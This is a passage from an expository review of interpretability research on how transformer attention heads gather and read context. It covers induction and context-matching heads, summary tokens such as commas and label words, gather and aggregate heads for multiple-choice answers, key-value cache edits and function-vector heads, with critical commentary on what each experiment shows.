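Saanum and colleagues propose that other heads first identify which chunk the text is in. They averaged each head's output over a chunk and trained a linear probe to predict whether the chunk repeated the previous one. They scored the probes by balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on repeated and changed chunks, so guessing gives 50%. With ordinary accuracy, a probe that always predicted "different" would score 77%, because only about 7 in 31 chunks repeat the previous one.

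Probes on several heads in each model were more than 90% accurate. The researchers call these context-matching heads. Probes for the larger groups were less accurate but still well above chance, and they did better in larger models. The heads that carried information about groups were always in later layers than those where probes for chunks were highly accurate, as one would expect if the model has to recognise chunks before groups of them.

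In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, context-matching head 13-4 (layer 13, head 4, both counted from 0) attends to the previous token, like the first head in the induction circuit. Another context-matching head, 14-8, attends to several preceding tokens at once.

A successful probe shows that a head's output contains information, but not that any later head uses it. This probe also tests whether the chunk has changed, which isn't quite the information an induction head needs. If the current chunk is "b c a" and the last one was "c b a", the induction head must find an older "b c a", and a signal that the chunk has changed doesn't locate it. Because the probe works on an average over the whole chunk, it also can't show that the information was there by the second token, when the model first needs it.

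However, head 13-4 seems to copy more than the identity of each previous token. All chunks contain the same tokens, so if the head copied only their identities, its average output would be nearly the same for every chunk. The small difference left at the boundary between chunks has no consistent direction, so a linear probe should gain little from it. Layers 0 to 12 may already have computed whether the chunk repeats, and the head may only pass the result on.

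### What the ablation establishes

In the ablation described earlier, the layer-13 head was 13-4 and the layer-14 head was induction head 14-3. Zeroing 13-4 mainly made 14-3 lose its preference for successors from the right chunk, which fell close to the chance level of 33% over 84 random sequences. If 13-4 supplied only the previous token's identity, zeroing it should instead have made 14-3 worse at finding successors.

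This result shows much more than the probe did. Heads 13-4 and 14-3 are in adjacent layers, and heads within a layer run in parallel, so the effect must pass from 13-4 to 14-3 either directly or through the MLP in layer 13. The effect is also selective, so zeroing 13-4 is unlikely to have simply broken everything downstream.

Zero ablation could still exaggerate the dependence. Telling the right successor from a wrong one probably depends on a smaller difference in attention scores than telling successors from other tokens, so even a nonspecific disturbance might erase that difference first. A better test would replace the head's output with its output from another chunk, which would be a normal vector with the wrong context. The head also writes at every position, so zeroing it changes both the queries and the keys of 14-3, and the experiment doesn't show which of them carries the context.

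One pair of heads shows only that the mechanism is possible. For broader evidence, Saanum and colleagues zeroed every head with a probe accuracy above 85%. This worsened the models' predictions and weakened their induction heads' preference for the right chunk, far more than zeroing the same number of random heads did. The results also held in Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B.

The comparison with random heads probably makes the evidence for this account look somewhat stronger than it is. The researchers drew the random heads only from those with a probe accuracy of at most 55%, which may include many heads that add little to the stream on such text. The group of context-matching heads contains ordinary previous-token heads, which any induction circuit needs, and its definition doesn't exclude induction heads. The group ablation therefore supports the claim that these heads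 matter for the task, but it is weaker evidence that they matter because they represent the chunk.

### Matching longer stretches of text

The model may not need to represent chunks, because an induction head could find the right successor by matching the last several tokens instead of one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) already allowed for this by defining the heads as matching "current and/or recent tokens".

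D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, worked out how a two-layer model can do it. In the first layer, $k$ heads each copy the token at one distance back, from 1 to $k$. A single head in the second layer then compares the last $k$ tokens with the $k$ tokens before each earlier position $s$ and attends to $s$ with a weight proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_{r \in M_s} \beta_r\Big)$$

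where $M_s$ is the set of places at which the two stretches agree and $\beta_r$ is how much a match at place $r$ counts. Partial matches still get some weight, so the head can fall back on them when no full match exists.

In the sequence above, let $k = 2$ and let each match multiply the weight by ten. The last two tokens are "b c".

| Earlier token | The two tokens before it | Matches with "b c" | Weight |
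| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a (3rd) | b c | 2 | 100 |
| c (4th) | c a | 0 | 1 |
| b (5th) | a c | 1 | 10 |
| a (6th) | c b | 0 | 1 |
| b (7th) | b a | 1 | 10 |
| c (8th) | a b | 0 | 1 |

The token "a" gets 101 of the total weight of 123, or 82%. If the head matched only the last token, "a" and "b" would tie at 11 each. But two tokens are not always enough. If the sequence also contained the chunk "a b c", then "b c" could be the end of that chunk, and any chunk might come next.

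Small transformers that D'Angelo and colleagues trained on random sequences showed the predicted attention patterns. Other models show signs of the same behaviour. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* reports that in a 7-billion-parameter model reading prose, the token after a match receives more than twice as much attention when two tokens match as when only one does, and more still when three match. That study ablated no heads, and it attributes under 2% of all attention to classic one-token induction. In the small diffusion language models of *Induction in Both Directions* (2026), adding matches two positions away from the masked token nearly doubled the induction score.

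Token matching explains much of what Saanum and colleagues observed, and they suggest that head 14-8 helps induction heads match longer stretches of tokens. It explains their test on ordinary language less well. In one prompt, the writer saw the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. The prompt ends with "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". Adaptive head 19-3 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while static head 2-3 attended about equally to both.

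The prompt contains a partial match, because "I liked San" resembles "I visited San" from the mention of San Antonio. But the researchers used 16 sentences and ran each with its two examples in both orders, and the adaptive heads still preferred the right successor. The link in meaning between the Alamo and San Antonio seems to matter, though the model could have got it from the prompt or from its training data. The researchers only inspected attention and didn't remove any context-matching heads, so the test doesn't show that the circuit from the chunk task also handles such sentences.

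### Why a head attends where it does

Kamath and colleagues developed a way to find what a query and a key have in common. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call each direction a feature and label it by the texts on which it is active. The residual stream at "Sally", for example, might contain a feature for first names and another for names of aunts and uncles.

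An attention score is a product of two vectors, so once both are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{a}\sum_{b} z_a(i)\, z_b(j)\; f_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, f_b \;+\; \text{remaining terms}$$

Here $f_a$ is the direction of feature $a$ and $z_a(i)$ is its strength at position $i$. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the same expansion. The remaining terms come from constant biases and from the part of the stream that the features don't capture.

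The researchers applied the method to the "Aunt Sally" prompt in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The heads that carry "Aunt" to "Sally" attend to "Aunt" mainly because a first-name feature in the query matches a feature for titles that precede names. At the second "Aunt", the induction heads attend to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. So even the previous-token step depends on content as well as position, and it stores something closer to "this is an aunt's name" at "Sally" than a copy of the token "Aunt".

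To test this, the researchers removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the keys at "Sally" in the important heads and left the values alone. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and produced generic names for aunts. This required changing between 3% and 10% of all heads. When the researchers froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that those other heads otherwise compensate.

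A score can also combine several independent matches. When a text contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", the score includes one match between "Mary" and "token after Mary" and another between features for aunts' and uncles' names.

In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, heads at the answer position attended to the option whose tokens carried a "correct answer" feature. The researchers tested this by weakening the feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one. Correctness is a latent variable, since the text never states which option is right, and here it steers attention through the keys. How the model computes the feature remains unclear, because the features don't capture most of the input from other tokens.

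The method explains scores, but the softmax turns scores into attention by comparing them across positions. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and a friend called Max. At the second "Aunt", the first-name match adds 1 to both names' scores, and the aunt match adds 2 to the score of "Sally". "Sally" therefore scores 3 and "Max" scores 1, which gives "Sally" 88% of the attention that the two names share. The first-name match supplies a third of the score of "Sally" but doesn't affect how the two names split that attention. For this reason, *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) decomposes the difference between two positions' scores. Kamath and colleagues can also compare positions, but only by manual inspection.

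### Induction heads throughout the model

If earlier heads steer later ones by writing to their keys and queries, the depth at which they do so bears on the idea that models gather context in early layers and read it in late ones. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) studied models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. They prompted the models with a list of 500 random words, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle. Most of the models gave the highest probability to the word that had come after the repeated word in the list.

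In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, this probability was about 0.005. Removing the 100 heads with the highest induction scores lowered it to 0.0002, while removing 100 random heads left it near 0.006. The result for base Gemma was less clear, because removing random heads also cut the probability from 0.071 to 0.005. Llama showed hardly any preference to remove. On a separate task of repeating lists of letters, however, removing 50 induction heads lowered Llama's recall from 0.98 to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90.

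The researchers then removed induction heads from only the top half or only the bottom half of the layers. Each removal had less effect than removing the same number of heads across all layers, so they conclude that these heads are spread throughout the model's depth. The experiment rules out a circuit that lies entirely in one half, but a cluster around the middle would give the same result because each half would contain only part of it.

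The induction scores themselves may also be unreliable. In base Mistral-7B, they averaged 0.54 across all heads, so the typical head would be giving more than half its attention to the successor whenever a random list repeats. With scores that high and that similar, ranking the heads may not separate induction heads cleanly from the rest.

Even so, the induction heads in Saanum and colleagues' 28-layer model are far apart. Static head 2-3 is at a fractional depth of 0.07, and adaptive heads 14-3 and 19-3 are at 0.50 and 0.68. Heads therefore read from earlier heads at many depths. Reading that depends on a wider context seems to require later layers, because earlier heads first have to collect that context.

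### Do predictions depend on them?

A head can show a clear induction pattern without being necessary for the behaviour. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, either on natural text alone or on natural text mixed with short repeated strings of random tokens. The repeated strings made induction heads appear in earlier layers in the two smaller models, but they did not reliably improve learning from examples in the prompt. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on a set of simple tasks such as capitalising a word.

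The researchers then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, which is one head per layer in models this small, and measured the relative change in accuracy on those tasks.

| Model size | Natural text, induction heads removed | Natural text, random heads removed | Repeated strings added, induction heads removed | Repeated strings added, random heads removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
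| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Sabry and Belz conclude that training on natural text makes models depend more heavily on fewer heads. Removing induction heads hurts those models most at every size, but the comparison with removing random heads is less consistent. At 0.5 billion parameters, the gap between removing induction heads and removing random ones is 10.4 points with natural text and 14.1 points with repeated strings. Removing random heads also improved the smallest model by 17%, so the measurements are noisy.

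A small drop doesn't show that a model can do without induction, either. Repeated strings may lead a model to develop several induction heads, so that removing one per layer leaves others to do the same job, as backup head B does in the toy model.

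## How is a passage condensed onto one token for later heads to read?

The first head in an induction circuit stores little more than the identity of a neighbouring token. Other heads store information about a longer span, such as the sentiment of a clause, often on a token that means little by itself. A token that holds such information is called a summary token and is often a comma, a line break or a name. In the toy model, the comma is the summary token.

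A model could also do without summary tokens, since reading head R could attend to "Bonjour" itself. A summary may be easier to use, because R has to find one position instead of several, and the model computes the summary once for all later tokens. Researchers have to test whether a real model reads the summary or goes back to the source words, and some obvious experiments would give the same result either way.

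### Summary or source words?

A researcher has to change either the word or the information about it that earlier heads wrote, and hold the other fixed, to separate their effects. Replacing "Bonjour" with "Hello" in the prompt changes both at once.

Suppose R uses both. It gives 0.25 of its attention to the comma, which supplies 1.6 along $c$, and 0.25 to "Bonjour", which supplies 2. The start token gets the rest and supplies nothing. With R's gain of 1.5,

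$$y = 1.5 \times (0.25 \times 1.6 + 0.25 \times 2) = 0.60 + 0.75 = 1.35$$

| Change made to R's inputs only | Loss in $y$ |
| --- | --- |
| Swap in the comma's value from an English prompt | 0.60 |
| Swap in the value of "Hello" for that of "Bonjour" | 0.75 |
| Block R's attention to the comma | 0.35 |
| Block R's attention to "Bonjour" | 0.55 |

Swapping the values that a head copies, while keeping its keys, query and attention weights fixed, shows what each route contributes. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) uses this kind of swap. Blocking attention gives smaller losses because the softmax redistributes the blocked share of attention to the remaining positions, one of which carries the same information.

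The timing of a block also matters, because if no token can attend to "Bonjour" from the start, E has nothing to write at the comma and the test again affects both routes. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) therefore hides a source passage only from tokens after a chosen point, leaves all stored vectors unchanged, and repeats the test with an unrelated passage of the same length.

### Sentiment on commas and names

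In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found summary tokens for sentiment in two older models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-2.8B. They first looked for a direction in the residual stream that separates positive from negative words. One of their methods subtracts the average vector at negative adjectives from the average at positive ones, and four other methods gave similar directions.

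On prompts like "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", heads 7.1 and 7.5 of GPT-2 small (layer 7, heads 1 and 5, counted from 0) attend from the second "movie" to the adjective ("incredible") and the verb ("enjoyed"), and write the sentiment of those words at the second "movie". Head 8.5 then attends from the last token mainly to that "movie". Head 9.2 attends to both that "movie" and the adjective, while heads 10.1 and 10.4 mostly attend directly to the adjective and verb.

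The model therefore uses both routes, and the summary seems to have the smaller effect. Patching the paths from heads 7.1 and 7.5 through the two heads that read "movie" changed the logit difference by only 7% and 4%. The gathering heads are also in layer 7, past the middle of the 12-layer model.

Pythia-2.8B relied more on summaries in a harder task. Each prompt describes one person who hates parties and another who loves them, mentions an invitation, and ends with words like "Jack feels very". The model has to choose between "excited" and "nervous". The heads that mattered most at the last token attended to the repeated name or to "feels". Heads at those two positions attended mostly to the comma after the relevant person's preference, so the sentiment passed through two summary tokens before reaching the last token.

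Three of the five most important heads worked at both stages, copying from the comma to the name or "feels" and from those tokens to the end of the prompt. The same head can gather at one position and read at another, so "gathering head" and "reading head" needn't refer to separate groups of heads.

Tigges and colleagues compared the summary with the source words by freezing all attention weights and swapping in values from prompts with the preferences reversed. The logit difference fell by 37% when they swapped only the values at the commas, by 38% when they swapped only those at the words before the commas, and by 75% when they swapped both. In this task, the commas mattered about as much as the phrases they followed.

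When the researchers inserted irrelevant text after each preference, the effect of swapping the periods grew relative to that of swapping the phrases. The ratio of the two effects was 0.29 with no extra text and 1.15 with 22 extra tokens. This ratio doesn't show whether the model used the periods more or the phrases less.

Tigges and colleagues tested Pythia-2.8B on real film reviews that contained a comma and that the model had already classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer lowered it to 62%. Since guessing gives 50%, the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. The 36% that the paper attributes to commas is this loss as a share of the 50 points above chance. Those 18 points are 47% of the 38 points lost when the direction was removed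 everywhere.

The commas' role looks smaller when measured by logit difference. It fell by 71% when the direction was removed from every token and by 18% when it was removed only at commas, about a quarter of the full drop. Accuracy changes only when a prediction flips, so it can exaggerate a modest loss in reviews that were close calls. The commas matter by either measure. Removing random directions from all tokens changed both by less than 1%.

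### Label words in worked examples

A few-shot classification prompt contains example texts with their labels, followed by a new text to classify. The label words seem to act as summary tokens.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, studied this in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers. They used four datasets, covering sentiment, emotion, news topics and types of question, with one example per class. In each layer they estimated the importance of every link between two positions as

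$$I_\ell = \Big|\sum_h A_{h,\ell} \odot \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{h,\ell}}\Big|$$

where $A_{h,\ell}$ contains the attention weights of head $h$, $L$ is the loss on the task, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. In early layers, the links that carry information from the example texts to the label words were important, and those from the label words to the last token were not. In deep layers, the links from the label words to the last token dominated. "Deep" here includes everything from about the midpoint.

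To test the first stage, the researchers stopped label words from attending to any earlier token in the first five layers of GPT2-XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. This changed predictions much more than doing the same in the last five layers or to random other words.

The comparison with the last five layers is weak evidence, though. Information a label word collects in layer 46 of 48 can affect the prediction only through the two layers above it, so blocking attention there should do little in any model. Blocking attention in the first five layers may also remove simpler information than the meaning of an example. If every label follows "Sentiment:", a previous-token head can mark the label as the word after that phrase, and an induction head needs this mark to find the label. Random words don't control for this, because no induction head has to find them.

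For the second stage, Wang and colleagues measured how well the last token's attention to each label word predicted the model's output. In deep layers the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, approached 0.8. This doesn't show what the label words had gathered, because a head that attends to "Positive" can raise that word's logit just by copying it. The gathered information may instead affect the keys, making one label word a better match for the new text.

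Two further results fit this reading. GPT2-XL tended to confuse labels whose key vectors were close together. Replacing the worked examples with precomputed vectors for the label words made inference 1.8 times faster and reduced performance only slightly, so those vectors must contain much of what the model takes from the examples.

### Gather and aggregate heads

Summarising is useful for multiple-choice questions, because the model has to compare several options and then output only a letter. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) describes a pair of heads that does this in Llama-3.1-8B. Head L16H22 (layer 16, head 22), which the paper calls a gather head, attends from the line break after each option to the words of that option and writes a summary at the line break. Head L17H24, an aggregate head, attends from the end of the prompt to the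 line breaks and gives most weight to the one after the correct option. It resembles the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attend to the option with a "correct answer" feature.

The main evidence comes from a heavily pruned model. Bick and colleagues removed layers from the top, leaving 18 of the 32, and stopped just before accuracy collapsed on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They then removed every head in the last two remaining layers except the two heads described above.

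| Heads left in layers 16 and 17 | MMLU | Average on knowledge benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L16H22 and L17H24 | 66.3% | 39.1% |
| L17H24 only | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| L16H22 only | 25.6% | 39.2% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 39.2% |

Guessing gives 25%. Removing a head didn't affect scores on the knowledge benchmarks, which grade the full text of an answer instead of a letter, so the removal didn't simply damage the model.

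The experiment shows that the two heads are enough to choose a letter when the lower layers are intact, and that each is essential when nothing can replace it. The full model may not depend on them, because pruning removed the later layers and 62 parallel heads that might have done the same work.

Individual heads matter much less in the full model. Bick and colleagues gave it a list of 20 words paired with numbers and asked for one word's number. Removing the gather head lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 76%, and removing the aggregate head instead lowered it to 62%. On MMLU, they removed groups of heads chosen by their effect on this lookup task. Accuracy fell from 68.1% to 61.9% without ten heads and to 38.1% without twenty. Multiple-choice answers in the full model therefore still depend on a small group of heads, about 2% of the 1,024, rather than on one pair.

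In another test on the pruned model, the researchers let the gather head (L16H22) attend only within each option and the aggregate head (L17H24) only to the line breaks. MMLU accuracy stayed the same, so the aggregate head doesn't need to attend to the words of the options. Each option's line break must carry at least the option's letter and some sign of whether the option is correct, but the experiments don't show which of these the gather head supplies.

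The two heads are in adjacent layers near the middle of the model, at fractional depths of 0.50 and 0.53. The search favoured a close pair because it looked for layers that become critical at the top of a pruned model. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that in other cases the two heads may be several layers apart, which makes pruning a poor way to find them.

### State-space and hybrid models

State-space models don't have attention heads. Each layer updates a fixed-size memory at every token and can't return to earlier positions, so the memory has to hold whatever the layer will need later. Researchers can still write each layer's output as a weighted mix of earlier positions and look for the same patterns they look for in attention heads.

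Bick and colleagues found both stages in two such models, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B (a state-space copy of Llama-3.1-8B). The patterns were less localized, with gathering components also drawing on text outside the option and aggregating components spreading their weight over the tokens around each line break. Aggregation also took more components. After pruning, Llama reached 98% of its MMLU score with one aggregate head, while Llamba reached 95% with two and Falcon-Mamba 86% with four.

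Removing 30 of these heads from the unpruned Llamba-8B lowered its MMLU accuracy only from 60.7% to 58.1%, while Llama-3.1-8B fell to 38.7%. Bick and colleagues conclude that state-space models spread the work over many weak heads. That may not apply to all state-space models, since Llamba-3B fell from 52.5% to 42.6% after losing ten heads.

The contrast was clearer when the researchers put Llama components into a state-space copy of Llama. They trained each layer of a new Llamba-8B separately to imitate the matching Llama layer. The assembled model did nearly as well as Llama on knowledge benchmarks (64% against 69%) but scored only 33% on MMLU, compared with 67%. Replacing a single layer with the original usually made little difference, but restoring layer 17 raised MMLU to 50%, and restoring only head L17H24 raised it to 44%.

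Hybrid models combine state-space layers with a few attention layers, and the attention layers seem to take over aggregation. In Zamba2-7B, which has six state-space layers for every attention layer, Bick and colleagues stopped nine attention heads from passing information to the last token. MMLU accuracy dropped from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the knowledge benchmarks stayed at about 70%. The heads could still gather text at the line breaks, because the intervention affected only the last token. The experiment therefore shows that the final reading step needs attention, but it doesn't show which layers write the summaries.

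### Facts that no head gathers

A summary token can also hold information that isn't in the text. Given "Beats Music is owned by", a model can answer "Apple" only from what it learned in training. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced such answers in GPT-J and the 48-layer GPT-2.

They first looked for information about the subject at the last token of its name. They converted the vector there into scores over the vocabulary, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and calculated what percentage appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This "attributes rate" rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In GPT-2, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor".

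The researchers then set the output of either the MLPs or attention at this position to zero for ten consecutive layers. Removing the early MLP outputs reduced the attributes rate in layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88%, while removing the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. Attention still contributed, presumably because only attention can combine the several tokens of a name like "Pietro Mennea". But most of the enriched representation came from the MLPs' parameters, so a latent representation on a summary token doesn't have to be produced by heads that gather context.

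Attention had a larger role in extracting the answer. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the subject in a group of middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which carry the relation "is owned by", lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the layers that mattered most for these words came earlier. The last token seems to collect the relation first and then use it to pick one attribute of the subject.

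For 68.2% of the questions, the attention output of at least one layer in GPT-2 favoured the model's final answer over every other token, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads don't simply copy the most prominent attribute. In about 30% of these extractions, the output-value weights of at least one head already linked the subject to the answer, so heads may store some of the facts.

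The later layers also depended on the early ones. When later attention layers were given the subject's vectors from an early layer, extraction became up to 50% less frequent.

The attributes rate is a rough measure because words in the same Wikipedia article need not be attributes of the subject, and because converting intermediate vectors into vocabulary scores is least reliable in early layers. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that blocking attention can miss information about the subject that has already reached other positions in lower layers, so they blocked several layers at once to reduce this problem.

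### When the summary and the source disagree

More recent experiments edit the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of every earlier position so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache contains everything that later tokens can read from a passage, and a researcher can change a source word's entries without changing those of the tokens after it.

Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, gave models an order's status and a rule, such as cancelling the order only if its status is pending, and asked them to decide whether to cancel. Li then changed the status after the model had processed the whole prompt. Updating only the status's cache entries did not change the decision. In Llama-3.1-8B, this update recovered −0.028 of the shift that a fresh run with the new status would have produced, where 1 is full recovery. Recomputing all the tokens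 after the status recovered 1.0.

The models had apparently stored something about the status on later tokens, which Li reports were disproportionately punctuation, line breaks and section breaks. In Qwen3 and Llama models, changing the eight most important positions recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision, compared with at most 0.035 for eight random positions. The storage was less concentrated in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, where the figures were 0.95 and 0.48.

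These tokens seem to hold a conclusion, not just a copy of the status. Li kept the status the same but changed one word of the rule, which reversed the correct decision. Transferring the later tokens' cache entries from this prompt carried over the reversed decision, but transferring the changed word's entries did not.

Mid-layer attention did most of the writing to these tokens (about 0.6 in Llama), and twelve late heads that attend to them recovered 0.78 of the decision. This roughly fits a division into heads that gather context and heads that read it, with many components writing and few reading.

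The edit creates a conflict between a new source and an old summary, and the model follows the summary. This doesn't show that the model can't use the source. When an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote out its reasoning before deciding, updating the status alone changed the decision in every case. The same model can therefore depend on a summary for an immediate answer and return to the source words when it reasons step by step. Li's work is a single-author company preprint that relies largely on short constructed prompts, so the figures of nearly 0 and 1 may not hold for ordinary documents.

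### Reading stored keys and values

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, measured the effects of stored keys and stored values separately in the 36-layer model Qwen3-4B. They asked it to pick an integer from 1 to 30, and it chose 17. It chose 15 instead when they changed the activation of one MLP neuron in layer 29 at the position just before the answer.

Both answers begin with the token "1", and the researchers removed the change before the model processed that token. The difference in the second digit could therefore come only from keys and values that layers 30 to 35 had stored at the earlier position. Replacing the keys and values in layers 32 and 33 moved the log odds of 7 against 5 by about 68% of the original effect. Replacing only the values moved them by about 54%, and replacing only the keys by about 14%.

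The edit mainly changed what later heads copied. Editing keys and values separately doesn't fully separate where heads attend from what they copy, because a change to either in layer 32 also affects the queries in layer 33. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) avoids part of this problem in models that process images and text. It recomputes one head's attention scores using the image keys from another prompt and leaves the head's values and all other heads unchanged.

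Huang and Liu also looked for the heads that read the stored values. Transferring the output of head 26 in layer 33 produced 82% of the effect of transferring all the heads in that layer, but only 36% of the original effect. This was enough to restore the answer 17. Transferring the other 31 heads together also restored it, though this moved the log odds less.

The answer changed so easily because the prompt was a near tie. Huang and Liu chose that prompt because it was the only one of 18 where an edit had switched the answer. On a new prompt, head 26 still accounted for 64% of the layer's total effect, but the answer stayed 17. The stored information was also an artificial change at one position rather than a summary of a passage. The experiment shows how late heads can read stored values, but not how often they do so in normal use.

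The components after head 26 also changed how much it influenced the prediction. Its output and the combined output of the other 31 heads had almost the same direct effect on the log odds (0.022 and 0.023), but their final effects were 0.153 and 0.034. This difference almost disappeared when Huang and Liu held the outputs of the last two MLPs fixed. Direct logit attribution would therefore have missed most of the difference between this reading head and the others, even though it is only three layers from the end of the model.

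## How do heads infer a task from examples in the prompt?

Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a language model will usually answer "late". No token states that the task is to give opposites, so the model has to infer it from the pairs. Researchers call this in-context learning. Plain induction can't supply the answer, because neither "early" nor "late" appears earlier in the prompt. *Label Words are Anchors* suggests that the label words may hold information about each pair, but the model still has to combine the pairs into one rule and apply it to "early". A small group of attention heads seems to do much of the combining.

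### Extracting a function vector

A function vector is a vector built from head outputs that makes a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. Todd and others and Hendel and others discovered such vectors at about the same time, in 2023. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use the procedure of Todd and others, which works like this for antonyms:

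1. Write many prompts that each contain ten antonym pairs and one new word. Run the model on them, record each head's output at the last token, and average it over the prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers within each prompt, so that "hot" might go with "short" and "tall" with "cold". The words stay the same, but the pairs no longer demonstrate a rule.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with that head's antonym average, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
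4. Do this for every head on many prompts, and rank the heads by the average rise. This is the average indirect effect, with an averaged output as the donor.
5. Add up the antonym averages of the top heads. The sum is the function vector for antonyms.
6. Add the sum to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt without antonym pairs, and check whether the model now answers with an antonym.

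If $\bar a_h$ is the average output of head $h$ on one task, the function vector for that task is

$$v = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top heads}} \bar a_h$$

Averaging a head's output over many prompts separates the task from the words in the examples. Suppose the first coordinate of the output means "give the opposite" and the second reflects the topic of the pairs. The head writes $(1, 0.8)$ after pairs about temperature and $(1, -0.8)$ after pairs about size. The average is $(1, 0)$, which keeps the task and drops the topic. Averaging also keeps anything the head writes on every text, so a function vector built from these averages isn't a pure representation of the task.

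Yin and Steinhardt built function vectors from the top 2% of heads and added them a third of the way up each model as it processed shuffled prompts. Over 40 tasks, this restored most of the accuracy that the models reach with correct examples, except in Pythia-2.8B.

The vector is the same whatever the last word of the prompt is, so it can't contain the answer. Later components have to combine "give the opposite" with "early" to get "late". Function-vector heads therefore fit the definition of gathering heads, although they write at the last token rather than at a summary token further back. The experiment doesn't identify the components that use the vector.

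### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Earlier work had mainly attributed in-context learning to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in twelve models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each head a function-vector score, its average indirect effect over many tasks, and the usual induction score, based on attention in repeated lists of random tokens. Then they took the top 2% of heads by each score.

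The induction heads and function-vector heads hardly overlapped. Seven models had no head in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. Induction heads were mostly in early-middle layers, and function-vector heads were slightly deeper. But the two scores were related. In most models, function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

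Because the two kinds of head are related, removing the heads with the highest induction scores can also remove function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They used mean ablation, replacing each removed head's output with its average over the whole task dataset, because an average over antonym prompts alone would restore the antonym function vector.

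The researchers removed between 1% and 20% of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks. When they removed induction heads, they spared those that also scored high as function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered it much more, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had similar effects. Removing induction heads did hurt accuracy when the researchers also removed the overlapping heads, so much of that damage probably came from heads that scored high on both measures. The same overlap could explain part of the drop that Sabry and Belz found when they removed induction heads.

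Earlier studies also used a different measure. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measured how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. By that measure, removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing function-vector heads in models above about 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models got larger. So a model can get better at predicting a long text without getting better at inferring a task from examples.

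The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect, because their score measures how much a head helps with few-shot prompts, and the ablation test measures much the same thing on other tasks. The induction score measures only attention on random tokens, and a head can attend to the right token without affecting any prediction. Ranking induction heads by their effect on predictions would make the comparison fairer.

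Some function-vector heads may develop from induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and those scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers saw no heads change in the opposite direction, and they suspect that induction helps a model learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism.

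They also consider whether these heads combine induction with something else. They argue against this by pointing out that removing function-vector heads outside the top induction group still lowers accuracy. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they spared only the top 2% of induction heads, so the removed heads could still include many with higher induction scores than 90% of all heads.

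### Three stages for an abstract rule

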